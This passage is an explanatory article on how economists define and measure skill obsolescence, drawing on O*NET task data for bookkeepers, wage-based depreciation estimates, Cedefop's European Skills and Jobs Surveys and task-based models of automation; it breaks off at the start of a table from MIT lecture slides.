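# Skill obsolescence and changing skill demand: how economists measure what technology does to workers' skills

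## What does it mean for a skill to become obsolete?

Skill obsolescence is the loss of value of a worker's skills. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, applies the term to two different conditions: when knowledge and skills are out of date, and when nobody wants them any more. A bookkeeper who can keep a flawless paper ledger has lost no ability, yet few employers will pay for that skill. Kaufman's 1974 definition, which Cedefop repeats in *Preventing skill obsolescence* (2012), is narrower, covering professionals who lack the current knowledge to do their work well. Economists care mostly about what a skill earns, so they tend to use the wider sense.

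That usage draws on the idea of human capital, the knowledge and skills that make a worker productive. Economists treat human capital as a stock, much as accountants treat a firm's machines. Schooling and practice add to the stock, while age, disuse and change in the world reduce it. Economists call the yearly loss depreciation. Unlike a used lorry, though, an accountant's training can't be sold, so it has no resale price for economists to look up. Rosen (1975), in *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, pointed out that workers instead rent out their knowledge, and that the wage is the rent. If pay is proportional to the services of knowledge, as much later research assumes, economists can work back from pay to human capital.

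### A bookkeeper's job, taken apart

A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as checking an invoice. A skill is a worker's capacity to perform tasks. An occupation is a cluster of similar jobs. That wording comes from a review of the main US database of occupations by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

That database is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network. The US Department of Labor launched it in 1998, according to *A database for a changing economy*, a summary of the same review, and it is free for anyone to use. O*NET holds profiles of more than 900 occupations and over 19,000 task statements. Its designers group the tasks into some 2,000 detailed work activities, then into 325 broader ones and 41 general ones, so that researchers can compare, say, a bookkeeper with a nurse. The information comes from people who do the jobs, occupational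 experts, analysts, job postings, and machine learning and AI. Much research on AI and work starts with these task lists. For example, an "AI exposure" score rates how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks.

O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks for an occupation that had about 1.6 million American workers in 2024 and a median wage of $50,670 in 2025. The tasks include matching order forms with invoices, preparing payroll and reconciling bank records. The skills in the profile include mathematics, active listening and critical thinking. Knowledge of accounting, number facility and the use of programs such as QuickBooks are under separate headings, though an economist would usually call all of them skills.

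The distinction between tasks and skills matters because many tasks use the same skill. A program that matches invoices to orders takes over one of a bookkeeper's 28 listed tasks, but the bookkeeper can still use their skill with numbers in the other 27. That skill loses much of its value only when software takes over enough of the tasks that use it, or when too many bookkeepers compete for the remaining work.

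An occupation can also keep its name while the work changes. According to an official description archived in 2004 under the same title, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, clerks "increasingly must be comfortable using computers". Today the first task in the profile is operating computers with accounting software. The profile still mentions typewriters and Internet Explorer, so the database lags behind the offices it describes.

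O*NET's methods also change. *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that release 30.2 introduced a new four-level scheme for how much preparation an occupation needs and new reference points on some rating scales. If an occupation's data differ between two releases, a researcher must first check whether the work changed or only how O*NET measures it.

### The ways a skill loses value

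De Grip and Van Loo reviewed the causes of obsolescence in *The economics of skills obsolescence* (2002), and later researchers have largely kept their scheme. It mainly distinguishes technical obsolescence, where the worker loses the skill itself, from economic obsolescence, where the worker still has the skill but its market value falls. The version below roughly follows Cedefop's *The skill matching challenge* (2010), with invented bookkeepers as examples.

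| Kind | Cause | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical: wear | Ageing, illness or injury | Failing eyesight slows the checking of figures |
| Technical: atrophy | Too little use, through unemployment, narrow specialisation or a job below the worker's training | After ten years on payroll alone, a clerk can no longer prepare a trial balance |
| Economic: job-specific | New technology or new ways of organising the work | The employer buys software that posts entries by itself |
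| Economic: sector-specific | Employment shrinks in an industry or occupation | A specialist in the accounts of coal mines finds fewer mines |
| Economic: firm-specific | Reorganisation or closure ends the job | Knowledge of one firm's clients and codes is worth nothing at the next firm |

Cedefop adds two peripheral kinds of obsolescence. One is an organisation's loss of knowledge when experienced people leave. The other is outdated beliefs about work, for which Thijssen coined the term "perspectivistic" obsolescence.

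The categories in the table can overlap in practice. In 2011 Cedefop surveyed workers aged 30 to 55 in Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Finland. About 21% of those who had interrupted their careers for less than a year experienced skill obsolescence, compared with over 30% of those away for more than five years. Some of this is surely atrophy, but someone who leaves an office for five years also comes back to different software, so the figures combine atrophy with the effects of changes in the job. A bookkeeper who loses work to a new program can experience both in the opposite order, with economic obsolescence first and atrophy during the unemployment that follows.

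The main reason to distinguish kinds of obsolescence is that they call for different remedies. A refresher course can restore a rusty skill, for example, but it does little for a worker whose skill is intact but no longer in demand. In *Skills obsolescence*, Van Loo, de Grip and de Steur (2001) ran four separate analyses and found that the effectiveness of remedies such as training varied considerably from one kind to another. They acknowledged that this approach ignores the links between kinds, which their data could not capture.

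### Inferring obsolescence from wages

Before this scheme existed, Rosen called a loss "obsolescence" if it occurred as calendar years passed and "depreciation" if it occurred as the worker aged. These terms correspond roughly to the economic and technical halves of the table, respectively. He also counted it as obsolescence when schools improve and older graduates fall behind younger ones without losing any skills.

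He began with a deliberately simple model. Suppose a worker's knowledge depreciates at a rate δ with each year of age, and each year's graduates leave school knowing a fraction γ more than the previous year's. If pay is proportional to knowledge, then in any single year a worker earns

(1 − δ) / (1 + γ)

times as much as a colleague one year younger. Put in a δ of 2% and a γ of 1%, and the answer, to two decimals, is 0.97. Swap the two values and it is 0.97 again. The census supplies one number, and there are two unknowns. In a single census a person who is a year older also left school a year earlier, so Rosen could not separate the effect of age from the effect of the "vintage" of the education. (Later economists also write of vintage-specific skills, which belong to one generation of a technology.)

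The simple model has a worse fault: it wrongly implies that older workers always earn less than younger ones. Earnings actually rise for at least 15 years after graduation at every level of schooling, because people go on learning at work. Rosen's fuller model includes this learning. It treats every job as a bundle of pay and instruction, and workers buy instruction by accepting lower pay for a while, as a management trainee does. They choose the sequence of jobs that maximises their lifetime earnings. As retirement approaches, new knowledge has fewer years in which to raise their earnings, and past a certain age workers stop buying it. From then on they add nothing to their stock of knowledge, so the path of their earnings shows the combined rate of loss.

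The idea is clever, but Rosen had too little data to apply it well. He used a one-in-a-thousand sample of the 1960 US census, which contained fewer than 20 college graduates at each age past 60. With so little usable data on earnings at older ages, he could offer only tentative lower bounds for white men, a loss of about 10% a year for college graduates and 15% for high school graduates. At those rates, knowledge would lose half its value in at most 6.6 years for college graduates and 4.3 years for high school graduates, which Rosen himself found implausible.

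Neuman and Weiss (1995), in *On the effects of schooling vintage on experience-earnings profiles*, took a more modest route and looked for a contrast. If schooling goes out of date, the pay advantage of educated workers should shrink as their school years recede, and it should shrink faster where technology moves faster. They compared high-tech and low-tech industries in the Israeli census of 1983 and found the stronger obsolescence effects in high-tech. Their method extends the Mincer equation, the standard formula that relates wages to schooling and experience. In the version that Walter and Lee (2021), in *Human capital depreciation and job tasks*, estimated, it runs:

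log wage = a + b × education + c × (education × experience) + d × experience + e × experience² + other factors

If c is negative, the wage premium for education shrinks with each year since school. Using German survey data from 1984 to 2017, Walter and Lee estimate that it shrinks by 1.1% a year for vocational training, 1.2% for university degrees and 1.4% for higher vocational training. They conclude that more advanced education depreciates faster, though the gap between 1.1% and 1.2% is well within the margin of error. "Experience" here means potential experience, which counts all the years since a person finished school, whether or not they were working, so a measure meant for economic obsolescence also includes some atrophy.

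The estimates that Walter and Lee collected from other researchers range from 0.4% a year for schooling in Spain in 2002 to between 11% and 17% for education in Britain and the Netherlands. Walter and Lee attribute the spread to differences in method, period and data, and they are probably right. But the highest estimate is about forty times the lowest, so quoting any one of them as the rate at which skills lose value would be misleading.

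### Why flat wages are ambiguous

Economists call it an identification problem when several different causes would produce the same observations. A bookkeeper's pay could stop rising at 50 because of obsolete skills, ordinary ageing, or a slump in demand for bookkeepers that has nothing to do with technology. More data of the same sort would not distinguish between these causes.

Selection can also lower average pay. If the best bookkeepers become accountants, average pay among the remaining bookkeepers will fall even though nobody's skills have lost value. Selection can hide a loss too, because people whose skills have gone out of date may stop working and drop out of the wage data. Rosen worried about this and counted everyone without work as earning nothing, which he admitted was a compromise.

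The pay a skill earns also depends on how many workers offer it. Manovskii and his co-authors examined the extra pay that American workers received for experience between 1968 and 2007. It changed a great deal, and they found that changes in the make-up of the workforce could explain nearly all of this, without any shift in what employers wanted. An economist who saw only that experienced workers' pay had fallen could easily have blamed technology.

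Earnings growth over a career also differs between generations. The earnings of American college graduates who started work in 1940 grew fourfold between the ages of 25 and 55, compared with 2.6-fold for those who started in 1980. For workers without a college education, the figures were 3.6-fold and 1.5-fold. Faster obsolescence would slow earnings growth in this way, but *Explaining Cross-Cohort Differences in Life-Cycle Earnings* (Kong, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2018) reproduced much of the slowdown with a model of schooling and learning on the job.

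A snapshot of pay by age is most misleading where an economy is changing fast. *Golden Ages*, a comparison of the American and Chinese labour markets, finds that in the United States such a snapshot looks much like the path of pay over a working life. In China the two differ greatly, because each generation has started work with more human capital than the last and the price of that capital has also changed. A 55-year-old Chinese worker may therefore earn less than a 35-year-old without ever having had a pay cut.

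### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct way to measure skill obsolescence would be to test workers repeatedly over the years, which Cedefop lists as an option. But such tests would detect only technical obsolescence. A bookkeeper who keeps a flawless paper ledger would pass every time, even if employers no longer needed that skill. In practice, researchers rely on surveys, task models, job adverts and earnings records, none of which gives a complete picture of obsolescence.

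Some researchers measure obsolescence by surveying workers or employers. Blechinger and Pfeiffer, for example, asked people how much of what they had learned as apprentices they could still apply. Such answers provide information that payroll records lack, but they depend on what people notice. Allen and de Grip, in *Kennisveroudering, levenslang leren en het risico op verlies van werk*, followed older workers over time and found that those in jobs with much to learn reported obsolescence more often, but were not significantly more likely to lose their employment because of it. Allen and van der Velden (2002), in *When do skills become obsolete, and when does it matter?*, likewise found no link between graduates' self-reported obsolescence and their wages. People may feel out of date partly because they work somewhere that changes quickly.

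Task models describe work as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. *Tasks at Work* (2026) explains that earlier models treated every technology as making workers or equipment more productive, which left little room for machines that take over a task. Before any wages change, a researcher can use a task model and a list of tasks like O*NET's to identify work that a technology could do. This method doesn't predict whether employers will buy the technology, or account for differences between workers in the same job, such as two bookkeepers.

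Job adverts show what employers are asking for in near real time, whereas conventional surveys may run only every two years and take a long time to publish (Cedefop, 2021). But an advert describes the worker an employer hopes to hire, who may differ considerably from the people already in the job. It is also hard to tell why a requirement has disappeared from adverts. Employers may have stopped needing word processing, for example, or they may have stopped mentioning it because every applicant can do it.

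Earnings records, usually from tax or social security files, follow the same people for years and show how much pay they lose. They list pay, employers and dates, but almost nothing about skills. To estimate how much of a fall in pay a particular event caused, economists often use difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm closes, and its bookkeepers, who earned $50,000, earn $42,000 two years later. Over the same two years, the pay of similar bookkeepers at firms that stayed open rises from $50,000 to $53,000. The method combines the $8,000 fall with the $3,000 rise the bookkeepers missed, for an estimated loss of $11,000.

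The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as inflation or two more years of age. It is valid only if the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel without the closure. Researchers can check whether pay moved in parallel in earlier years, but they cannot prove that it would have continued to. The estimate also depends on the choice of comparison group. If new software has cut the value of every bookkeeper's skills equally, a comparison among bookkeepers does not show that loss, and the researcher needs a comparison group from another occupation. The $11,000 is also a total that the comparison does not break down by cause. It may include the lost value of knowing the old firm's systems, a seniority premium that no new employer will match, and pay lost during months spent looking for work.

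## What do workers and employers say about skills going out of date?

Earnings records show how much pay a bookkeeper has lost, but not which parts of the job have changed. Researchers can learn that from surveys. In some, people estimate how much of their knowledge is obsolete or soon will be, while in others they report only events, such as whether new software took over a task. The share of workers who report being affected ranges from 4% to almost half, mostly because the questions differ.

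### How much of a degree goes out of date?

Allen and van der Velden asked Dutch graduates to assess their own skills. By their own assessment, almost a third of the skills they had gained in tertiary education were obsolete seven years later, on average. At a steady rate, that is a loss of between 5% and 6% a year, more than four times the 1.2% that Walter and Lee inferred from wages for German university degrees.

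Both estimates could be right, because the share of a worker's skills that becomes obsolete can differ from the share of their value that is lost. An accounting graduate may count knowledge of an old tax code and a discontinued program as obsolete while earning a living from double-entry bookkeeping, which has hardly changed. This may be why the graduates' skill obsolescence had no link with their wages. Allen and van der Velden also found no link with investment in further training, and only a weak one with the skills the graduates currently lacked.

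The answers were still informative, since graduates whose field of work was changing rapidly reported much more obsolescence, as one would expect. But so did graduates whose education had shortcomings, which suggests that some of the lost third of skills had little value even at graduation. Seven years later, skills that were outdated when taught look the same as skills that became outdated afterward. If fast-changing fields both wear out skills and pay well, the two effects on pay could also cancel out. Obsolescence was as common among graduates of generic fields of study as among graduates of specific ones.

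### Building a measure from two answers

In 2014 Cedefop surveyed about 49,000 employees across the European Union for its first European Skills and Jobs Survey. It asked whether the technologies they used at work, such as machines or computer systems, had changed in the past five years, or since they started the job. It also asked how likely several of their skills were to become outdated in the next five years.

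*Skills-displacing technological change and its impact on jobs* (McGuinness, Pouliakas and Redmond, 2023) counts workers as affected by such change if the technology they used had changed and they also expected some of their skills to become outdated. Both conditions are needed because a new program may leave a worker's skills intact, and skills can go out of date for other reasons, such as a change in the law. By this measure, technology was displacing the skills of 16% of EU workers, ranging from under 7% in Bulgaria to 28% in Estonia.

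Cedefop combined the same two answers and got 10%, with 4% in Bulgaria and 23% in Estonia. The most likely explanation for the difference is the cut-off. Cedefop counted only the 21% of employees who thought it "very likely" that their skills would become outdated. Another 26% thought it "moderately likely", and including them would more than double the group. The contrast between Estonia and Bulgaria remains with either cut-off, but the overall percentage depends heavily on which one is used.

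Cedefop's version divides the workforce as follows:

| | Very likely that skills will become outdated | Less likely | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology changed | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| Technology did not change | 11% | 46% | 57% |

About 23% of workers whose technology had changed thought it very likely that their skills would become outdated, compared with about 19% of those whose technology had not changed. If technological change and this expectation were unrelated, 9% of workers would still report both, and 10% did. So, at least with this cut-off, recent technological change is a poor predictor of who expects their skills to go out of date. Calling the 10% "technological" obsolescence is a weakness of the measure, because it assumes a cause that the workers may not have had in mind.

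The measure is also based on an expectation. A worker can be among the 16% without having lost any skill yet, and nobody checked five years later whether the skills had become outdated.

The affected workers' reports about their jobs are more encouraging. In a short account of the research, *How does technological change really impact jobs and workers?*, McGuinness, Redmond and Pouliakas (2021) explain that these workers tended to find their jobs becoming more complex, compared with unaffected workers. They also received more training on the job. ITIF (2019), an American think tank, reports that in an earlier version of the study their jobs were 9% more complex and their pay was 2% higher. McGuinness and his co-authors take this as evidence of task reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage.

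That may well be true, but the affected workers were also better educated and more likely to have been promoted by their current employer. A promotion makes a job more complex with or without new software. Jobs also normally become more complex as people settle into them. Only 4% of all employees in the survey reported that their tasks had become less varied since they started, and 17% reported no change. Despite their better pay and training, the affected workers felt less secure in their jobs.

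Workers who expect their skills to go out of date are not necessarily in declining occupations. In Cedefop's analysis, computing professionals and technicians had the least stable skills, ahead of managers, teachers and engineers, while cleaners and drivers had some of the most stable. Yet Cedefop expected employment to grow for computing professionals between 2015 and 2025 and to fall for numerical clerks, the group that includes bookkeepers. Clerks' jobs may disappear even if the skills they require stay the same.

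### What new technology did to tasks in 2021

Cedefop repeated the survey in the summer of 2021 with 46,213 employees in the EU, Norway and Iceland, and asked more about what had happened at work. In the questionnaire for its *2nd European Skills and Jobs Survey*, Cedefop asked whether, in the last 12 months, people had to "learn to use any new computer programs or software" for their main job. A matching question covered computerised machinery, and both excluded "minor or regular updates". People who answered yes then said whether two statements were true of them: "You now do some different or new tasks" and "You now do not do some tasks you did before".

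This is a better way to ask, because a bookkeeper can more easily remember whether she stopped matching invoices by hand than estimate what share of her skills is obsolete.

McGuinness, Redmond and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Change and the Upskilling of European Workers*, used the answers to sort employees into five groups and compared how many in each group did job-related training during the year. The last column shows each group's difference in training from the group with no new technology, after adjusting for education, hours, industry, country, computer use and several other factors.

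| Experience in the past year | Share of employees | Had training | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new technology to learn | 58% | 51% | – |
| New technology, same tasks | 14% | 74% | +14 points |
| New technology, tasks lost only | 5% | 81% | +20 points |
| New technology, tasks gained only | 10% | 84% | +23 points |
| New technology, tasks both lost and gained | 13% | 88% | +26 points |

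Most employees had nothing new to learn, even while the pandemic was pushing much office work online. Among those who did, the most common result was no change in their tasks. Only about one in nine lost tasks without gaining any. Countries where more employees lost tasks also tended to have more who gained them. In Ireland, for example, 22% of employees had both lost and gained tasks, compared with only 5% in Cyprus.

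These shares describe only the people who answered. Cedefop's *Challenging digital myths* weights the answers to represent the workforce, and the share who had to learn a new technology is then 35% rather than 42%. It is probably lower partly because large countries such as Germany and France, where about two thirds of respondents had nothing new to learn, count for more. The weighted figure is the better guide to Europe as a whole. It does not show that change has slowed since 2014, when the figure was 43%, because the earlier question covered up to five years and people could say yes without having learned anything.

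Researchers also disagree somewhat about who loses tasks. Cedefop describes these workers as typically less educated and in manual or elementary jobs. McGuinness and colleagues found that 64% of those who only lost tasks had a higher education, compared with 47% of those with no new technology. The conflict may partly come from the choice of comparison. Among people who learned a new technology and kept the same tasks, 66% had a higher education, so the workers who lost tasks were slightly less educated than this group. McGuinness and colleagues also found no sign that lost tasks were concentrated in repetitive jobs, where many earlier researchers expected them.

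### Does more disruption mean more training?

Training rises at each step in the table. The differences in training were still between 13 and 23 points when McGuinness and colleagues matched each worker who had learned a new technology with a similar worker who had not. They also calculated that an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain away the results only if it at least doubled a worker's odds of encountering the new technology.

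Some of the gap, though, follows almost automatically from the survey's definition of training, which includes instruction from a designated trainer or supervisor. An employee whose supervisor taught her a new accounting program has both "learned new technology" and "had training". The definition can't explain why training was more common when tasks also changed, since everyone in those groups had learned something new, but a program that changes someone's tasks is probably also harder to learn.

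McGuinness and colleagues treat participation in training as a sign of how much training workers need. But the survey records how much they got, so a worker who needed a course and was refused one looks the same as a worker who needed nothing. Cedefop also asked about need more directly, and about 52% of employees felt they had to develop their digital skills further, at least moderately, to do their job better. That share rose to 65% among those who had recently learned a new technology. Only 26% of all employees had trained to improve their digital skills in the previous year.

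Most workers who had learned a new technology did so quickly. Asked about the one they used most, 48% said they needed less than a week to use it well, 30% said one to four weeks, and the other 22% said they needed more than a month or were still learning. Most of these workers did nothing like preparing for a new occupation, so their experience is a poor guide to how reskilling would go.

### The people the surveys miss

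McGuinness and colleagues argue that the small share of workers who only lost tasks casts serious doubt on predictions of large-scale job destruction. The survey left out most people whose jobs had disappeared, so it cannot support that conclusion.

The survey covers only people with a paid job, so it can miss the harm to workers displaced by technology. Suppose a bookkeeper lost her job to new software in March 2021. If she was still looking for work in July, her interview would have ended after a few questions. If she had become a delivery driver, she would have stayed in the sample, but the questions would have been about her new job, and she might truthfully have answered that she had learned no new software and lost no tasks. The colleagues who kept their jobs would have reported new software, new tasks and some training, so the survey would record the office as a case of successful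 upskilling. Cedefop acknowledges the problem, describing its respondents as employees who "survived" displacement by technology.

The survey also leaves out the self-employed, so it can't detect a freelance translator's loss of clients, and everyone under 25, including many people looking for a first job. It even misses some employees who lost tasks, because Cedefop asked about changes in tasks only if people had learned a new technology. If head office installs a system that matches invoices and a branch clerk stops receiving them, the clerk has nothing new to learn and is counted in the 58%.

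A survey that follows the same people over time can avoid part of this problem, because it records who stops working. Allen and de Grip had such data and found that older workers who felt their skills were obsolete did not face a significantly higher risk of losing employment. Their explanation is that jobs with much to learn also come with more training, which lowers the risk.

Workers can also make the opposite mistake and feel safe when they are not. About 13% of employees in the 2021 survey used no digital technology at work. They were less likely than others to think that computers could do their job, although Cedefop considers their jobs more susceptible to automation. But Cedefop bases this on the kinds of tasks they do, not on a count of jobs lost, so the workers aren't necessarily wrong.

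### Fears and forecasts

In 2021, 35% of employees believed that new digital technologies in their workplace could or would do part or all of their job, and 45% thought they needed or would need new knowledge and skills because of them. But only 14% had stopped doing some of their tasks because of new technology, and 4% had lost tasks without taking on others. Cedefop concludes that misinformation about technology and lack of exposure to it largely explain employees' fears.

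This seems unfair to the workers. The question about fears covers any part of the job and has no time limit, while the question about lost tasks covers one year. If a random 14% of all workers lost some tasks each year, more than 35% would have lost some within three years. Many of those who expected technology to take over part of their job could have been right.

The answers also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The ten studies in *Human-centred digital transitions and skill mismatches in European workplaces* (Pouliakas and Santangelo, 2026) still use the 2021 data. Cedefop has announced a third wave of the survey, which should give a first look at how workers' answers have changed since then.

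For *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the World Economic Forum surveyed over 1,000 leading global employers, which together have more than 14 million workers in 55 economies. On average, the employers expected 39% of workers' core skills to change by 2030. That was down from 44% in the 2023 edition but above the 35% that employers predicted in the first edition in 2016.

The 39% of skills expected to change includes skills that become more important as well as those that become obsolete. Employers expected the fastest growth in AI and big data, followed by cybersecurity and technological literacy. The only notable net decline they expected was in manual dexterity, endurance and precision, though only 24% of employers foresaw a decrease. They also expected a small net decline in reading, writing and mathematics.

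The World Economic Forum suggests that the fall from 44% to 39% may reflect better preparation, since the share of the workforce that had completed training rose from 41% to 50% between the two editions. Employers may also just have become less alarmed as the pandemic receded. The series can't settle this because it compares forecasts with earlier forecasts, not with what happened. The 2016 forecast is now old enough to check, but that would require a way to count how many of a worker's core skills had changed, which employers' general impressions don't provide. Answers from large international companies may also poorly represent the small firms where many people work.

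The same report includes an even less direct measure, for which the job-search company Indeed had the AI model GPT-4o rate its own ability to replace people in more than 2,800 skills. The ratings were "very high" for none of the skills and "low" or "very low" for 69% of them. They are a model's assessment of itself, and newer models surpassed GPT-4o long ago.

A more promising design is to ask workers about their tasks instead of about obsolescence. *Taken en vaardigheden op het werk, 2012-2024* (ter Weel, van den Berg and colleagues, 2025) analyses three rounds of the Dutch Skills Survey, in which workers reported how important various tasks are in their work and how effectively they perform them. In principle, researchers can use the answers to distinguish the two main kinds of obsolescence. The loss is economic if preparing accounts by hand becomes less important while clerks remain good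 at it, and technical if the task stays important but clerks get worse at it. Workers still have to judge their own performance, but they don't have to predict the future or decide what counts as obsolete.

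## Why does technology raise the value of some skills and lower that of others?

A survey can record that a bookkeeper stopped matching invoices and started handling customers' queries, but economists need a model to work out how the change affects her pay. They have built several since the 1970s, mostly to correct an earlier model that didn't fit the facts.

### A race between schools and technology

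In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described pay inequality as a race. Technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools and universities raise the supply, and the pay gap depends on whether demand or supply grows faster. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, expressed this idea as an equation and estimated it for the United States. They divided workers into college graduates and high school workers. Someone with some college but no degree counted as 0.29 of a graduate and 0.69 of a high school worker.

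log (graduate wage / high school wage) = (1/σ) × [D − log (supply of graduates / supply of high school workers)]

The left side measures the graduate wage premium. D is the demand for graduates relative to high school workers, whatever the cause. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If σ is 1.4, a 10% rise in graduates' relative wage leads employers to cut their use of graduates relative to high school workers by about 14%.

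Suppose graduates earn $30 an hour and high school workers earn $20. If the number of graduates per high school worker rises by 10% and demand stays the same, the wage ratio falls by about 10% ÷ 1.4, or 7%. Graduates then earn about $28 for every $20 that high school workers earn.

To estimate σ, Katz and Murphy assumed that demand for graduates grew at a steady rate:

log wage ratio = −0.709 × log supply ratio + 0.033 × year + constant

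Dividing 1 by 0.709 gives an elasticity of 1.41. The relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5% a year, which on its own would have lowered the wage ratio by 3.2% a year. Growing demand raised it by 3.3% a year, so the wage ratio rose slightly even though graduates became far more plentiful. Their supply grew fastest in the 1970s, when the wage ratio fell, and more slowly in the 1980s, when the ratio rose sharply.

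The usual explanation for the growth in demand is skill-biased technical change, meaning technical change that favours more educated workers over less educated ones. But Katz and Murphy did not observe technology; they inferred demand from wages and supply, and for any value of σ, some path of demand fits the data perfectly. They were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 yearly observations, and the equation fits poorly around 1980. They checked whether imports or the growth of particular industries could explain the demand for graduates, and found both effects too small. Technology is a plausible explanation for the rest, but other changes inside firms, such as new ways of organising work, would look the same in the data.

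The model also barely allows for obsolescence. Technology makes each group of workers more productive at everything it does, which raises everyone's pay, though at different rates. A high school worker's skills can lose value relative to a college graduate's, but not in absolute terms. Yet Acemoglu and Autor (2010) point out in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* that the real earnings of low-skilled American workers, especially men, fell over several decades.

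Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, found another problem in the arithmetic. With an elasticity of 1.4, making graduates 1% more productive raises their premium by only about 0.3%, because the extra work they produce also becomes cheaper. To explain how the premium changed between 1963 and 1987, graduates' productivity would have had to grow by 11.3% a year. That would have raised productivity across the whole economy by at least 1.9% a year, but it grew by only 1.2%.

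### Fewer jobs in the middle

The pattern of job growth is even harder to reconcile with a model of two groups. The table uses data on American occupations from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), with pay in constant dollars.

| Occupations | Average hourly pay, 1980 | Share of employment, 1980 | Change in share by 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers and executives | $22 | 12.6% | +4.0 points |
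| Professionals | $20 | 16.0% | +6.3 points |
| Production workers | $16 | 16.6% | −8.1 points |
| Clerical and administrative workers | $14 | 16.2% | −3.7 points |
| Cleaning and protective services | $11 | 3.5% | +0.7 points |
| Health services, such as nursing aides | $10 | 1.5% | +1.3 points |
| Personal services | $9 | 4.3% | +2.4 points |

Employment moved from middle-paid occupations towards the best and worst paid, though some badly paid work, such as farm work, shrank. Acemoglu and Autor report similar changes in the European Union. If technology simply favoured the educated, jobs for nursing aides and waiters should have shrunk faster than jobs for clerks.

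In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane offered an explanation now known as the routine-task hypothesis. Computers at the time could do only what programmers could write down as explicit rules. Recording transactions and reconciling bank statements take some training, but they follow such rules. Persuading a client and cleaning a hotel room do not, though most people can clean a room with hardly any training. Workers' exposure to computers therefore depended on how closely their jobs followed rules, and the jobs that followed rules most closely were largely in offices and factories, in the middle of the pay scale.

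There is strong evidence that demand for routine work has fallen. Over four decades, employment in occupations with many routine tasks shrank substantially across industrialised countries. Work also became less routine within occupations. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) reviews research that found most of the shift towards analytical and social tasks happened inside occupations, as when bookkeepers stopped adding up columns and took on other work. The cause of the decline is less certain than the decline, because the same technology also made it easier to send routine work abroad.

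The hypothesis is a limited guide to skills for two reasons. First, pay in routine occupations has not consistently fallen, although it would be expected to if demand for the work had collapsed. Second, AI systems that learn from examples do not need a programmer to write down the rules. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, describes AI as a threat mainly to cognitive, non-routine tasks, which earlier computers had not displaced.

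### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Acemoglu and Autor generalised the idea. In their model, each task goes to the cheapest option among low-, medium- and high-skilled workers, machines and foreign suppliers. Suppose an accountant costs $60 an hour and checks 30 invoices in that time, at $2 each, while a clerk costs $20 an hour and checks 20, at $1 each. The accountant is faster, but the clerk has the comparative advantage and gets the task. If a program can then check an invoice for 10 cents, the clerk loses the task despite being no worse at it than before. This is economic obsolescence, and in this model it can lower a worker's pay in absolute terms.

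Whether pay falls depends on three effects. In a hypothetical economy, 100 tasks produce $1,000 a day, and spending is split equally among them. Ten workers do 60 of the tasks and machines do the other 40, so the workers earn $600 in total.

| | Tasks done by people | Output | Pay per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 60 of 100 | $1,000 | $60 |
| Task displacement: machines take over 10 tasks | 50 of 100 | $1,000 | $50 |
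| Productivity effect: lower costs raise output by 10% | 50 of 100 | $1,100 | $55 |
| Task reinstatement: people get 25 new tasks | 75 of 125 | $1,100 | $66 |

Without the new tasks, output would have to rise by 20% to bring pay back to $60. How much output rises depends on how much money the machines save. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker takes over as many tasks as a much cheaper one but adds little to output, so Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that mediocre automation is the most likely to lower wages.

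In their model, the wage ratio between graduates and less educated workers also rises when machines displace the less educated. If these workers lose 10% of their tasks, the ratio rises by about 10% ÷ 1.4, or 7%. That is as much as it fell in the earlier example, when the relative supply of graduates grew by 10%. This solves the problem with the arithmetic, because the ratio can rise without graduates becoming more productive. If automation reduces the cost of a task by 30%, as industrial robots do, productivity growth of only 0.54% a year is enough to explain the graduate premium between 1963 and 1987.

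To test the framework, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 44 American industries. They measured displacement as the fall in workers' share of an industry's income that changes in wages and the cost of capital could not explain. Between 1987 and 2016, an extra 10% of displacement was associated with an 8% increase in the relative demand for college workers. Displacement accounts for about 30% of the differences between industries but less of the national trend. By their figures, it could explain at most 0.44 percentage points of the 2.4% annual growth in relative demand for college workers. The measure is indirect, since rising profit margins can reduce workers' share of income without any automation.

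They also found that from 1947 to 1987, industries that created more new tasks shifted their demand towards less educated workers. After 1987, such industries shifted it towards graduates instead. In the invented economy, 25 new tasks raised everyone's pay because all ten workers could do them. But a displaced typist gains much less from new programming jobs that she can't do.

In the framework, technology does not have to favour the educated. In the nineteenth century, factories replaced skilled artisans with workers who needed few skills. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that AI could likewise take over the tasks of skilled workers, which would lower the graduate wage premium.

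### Why bookkeepers' pay rose

The number of tasks an occupation loses is still not enough to predict its pay. Computers took over much of the routine work of both bookkeepers and stock clerks, with opposite effects on employment and pay. Between 1980 and 2018, by Autor and Thompson's estimate, the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. (These counts come from household surveys and are not comparable with O*NET OnLine's figure for 2024.) The number of stock clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

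Autor and Thompson attribute the difference between bookkeepers and stock clerks to which tasks computers took over. Most occupations combine tasks that need special training with tasks that almost anyone could do, and separating them is often impractical. For example, professionals file their own travel receipts because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. Computers took over bookkeepers' basic record-keeping and left them with problems that required judgement. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and it paid more. For stock clerks, computers took over the difficult tasks, such as compiling inventories and computing prices. The remaining tasks were counting, weighing and shelving, which many more people could do.

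Lecture slides from MIT (2026) set out the argument for an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks:

| | Machines take the easier tasks | Machines take the expert tasks |
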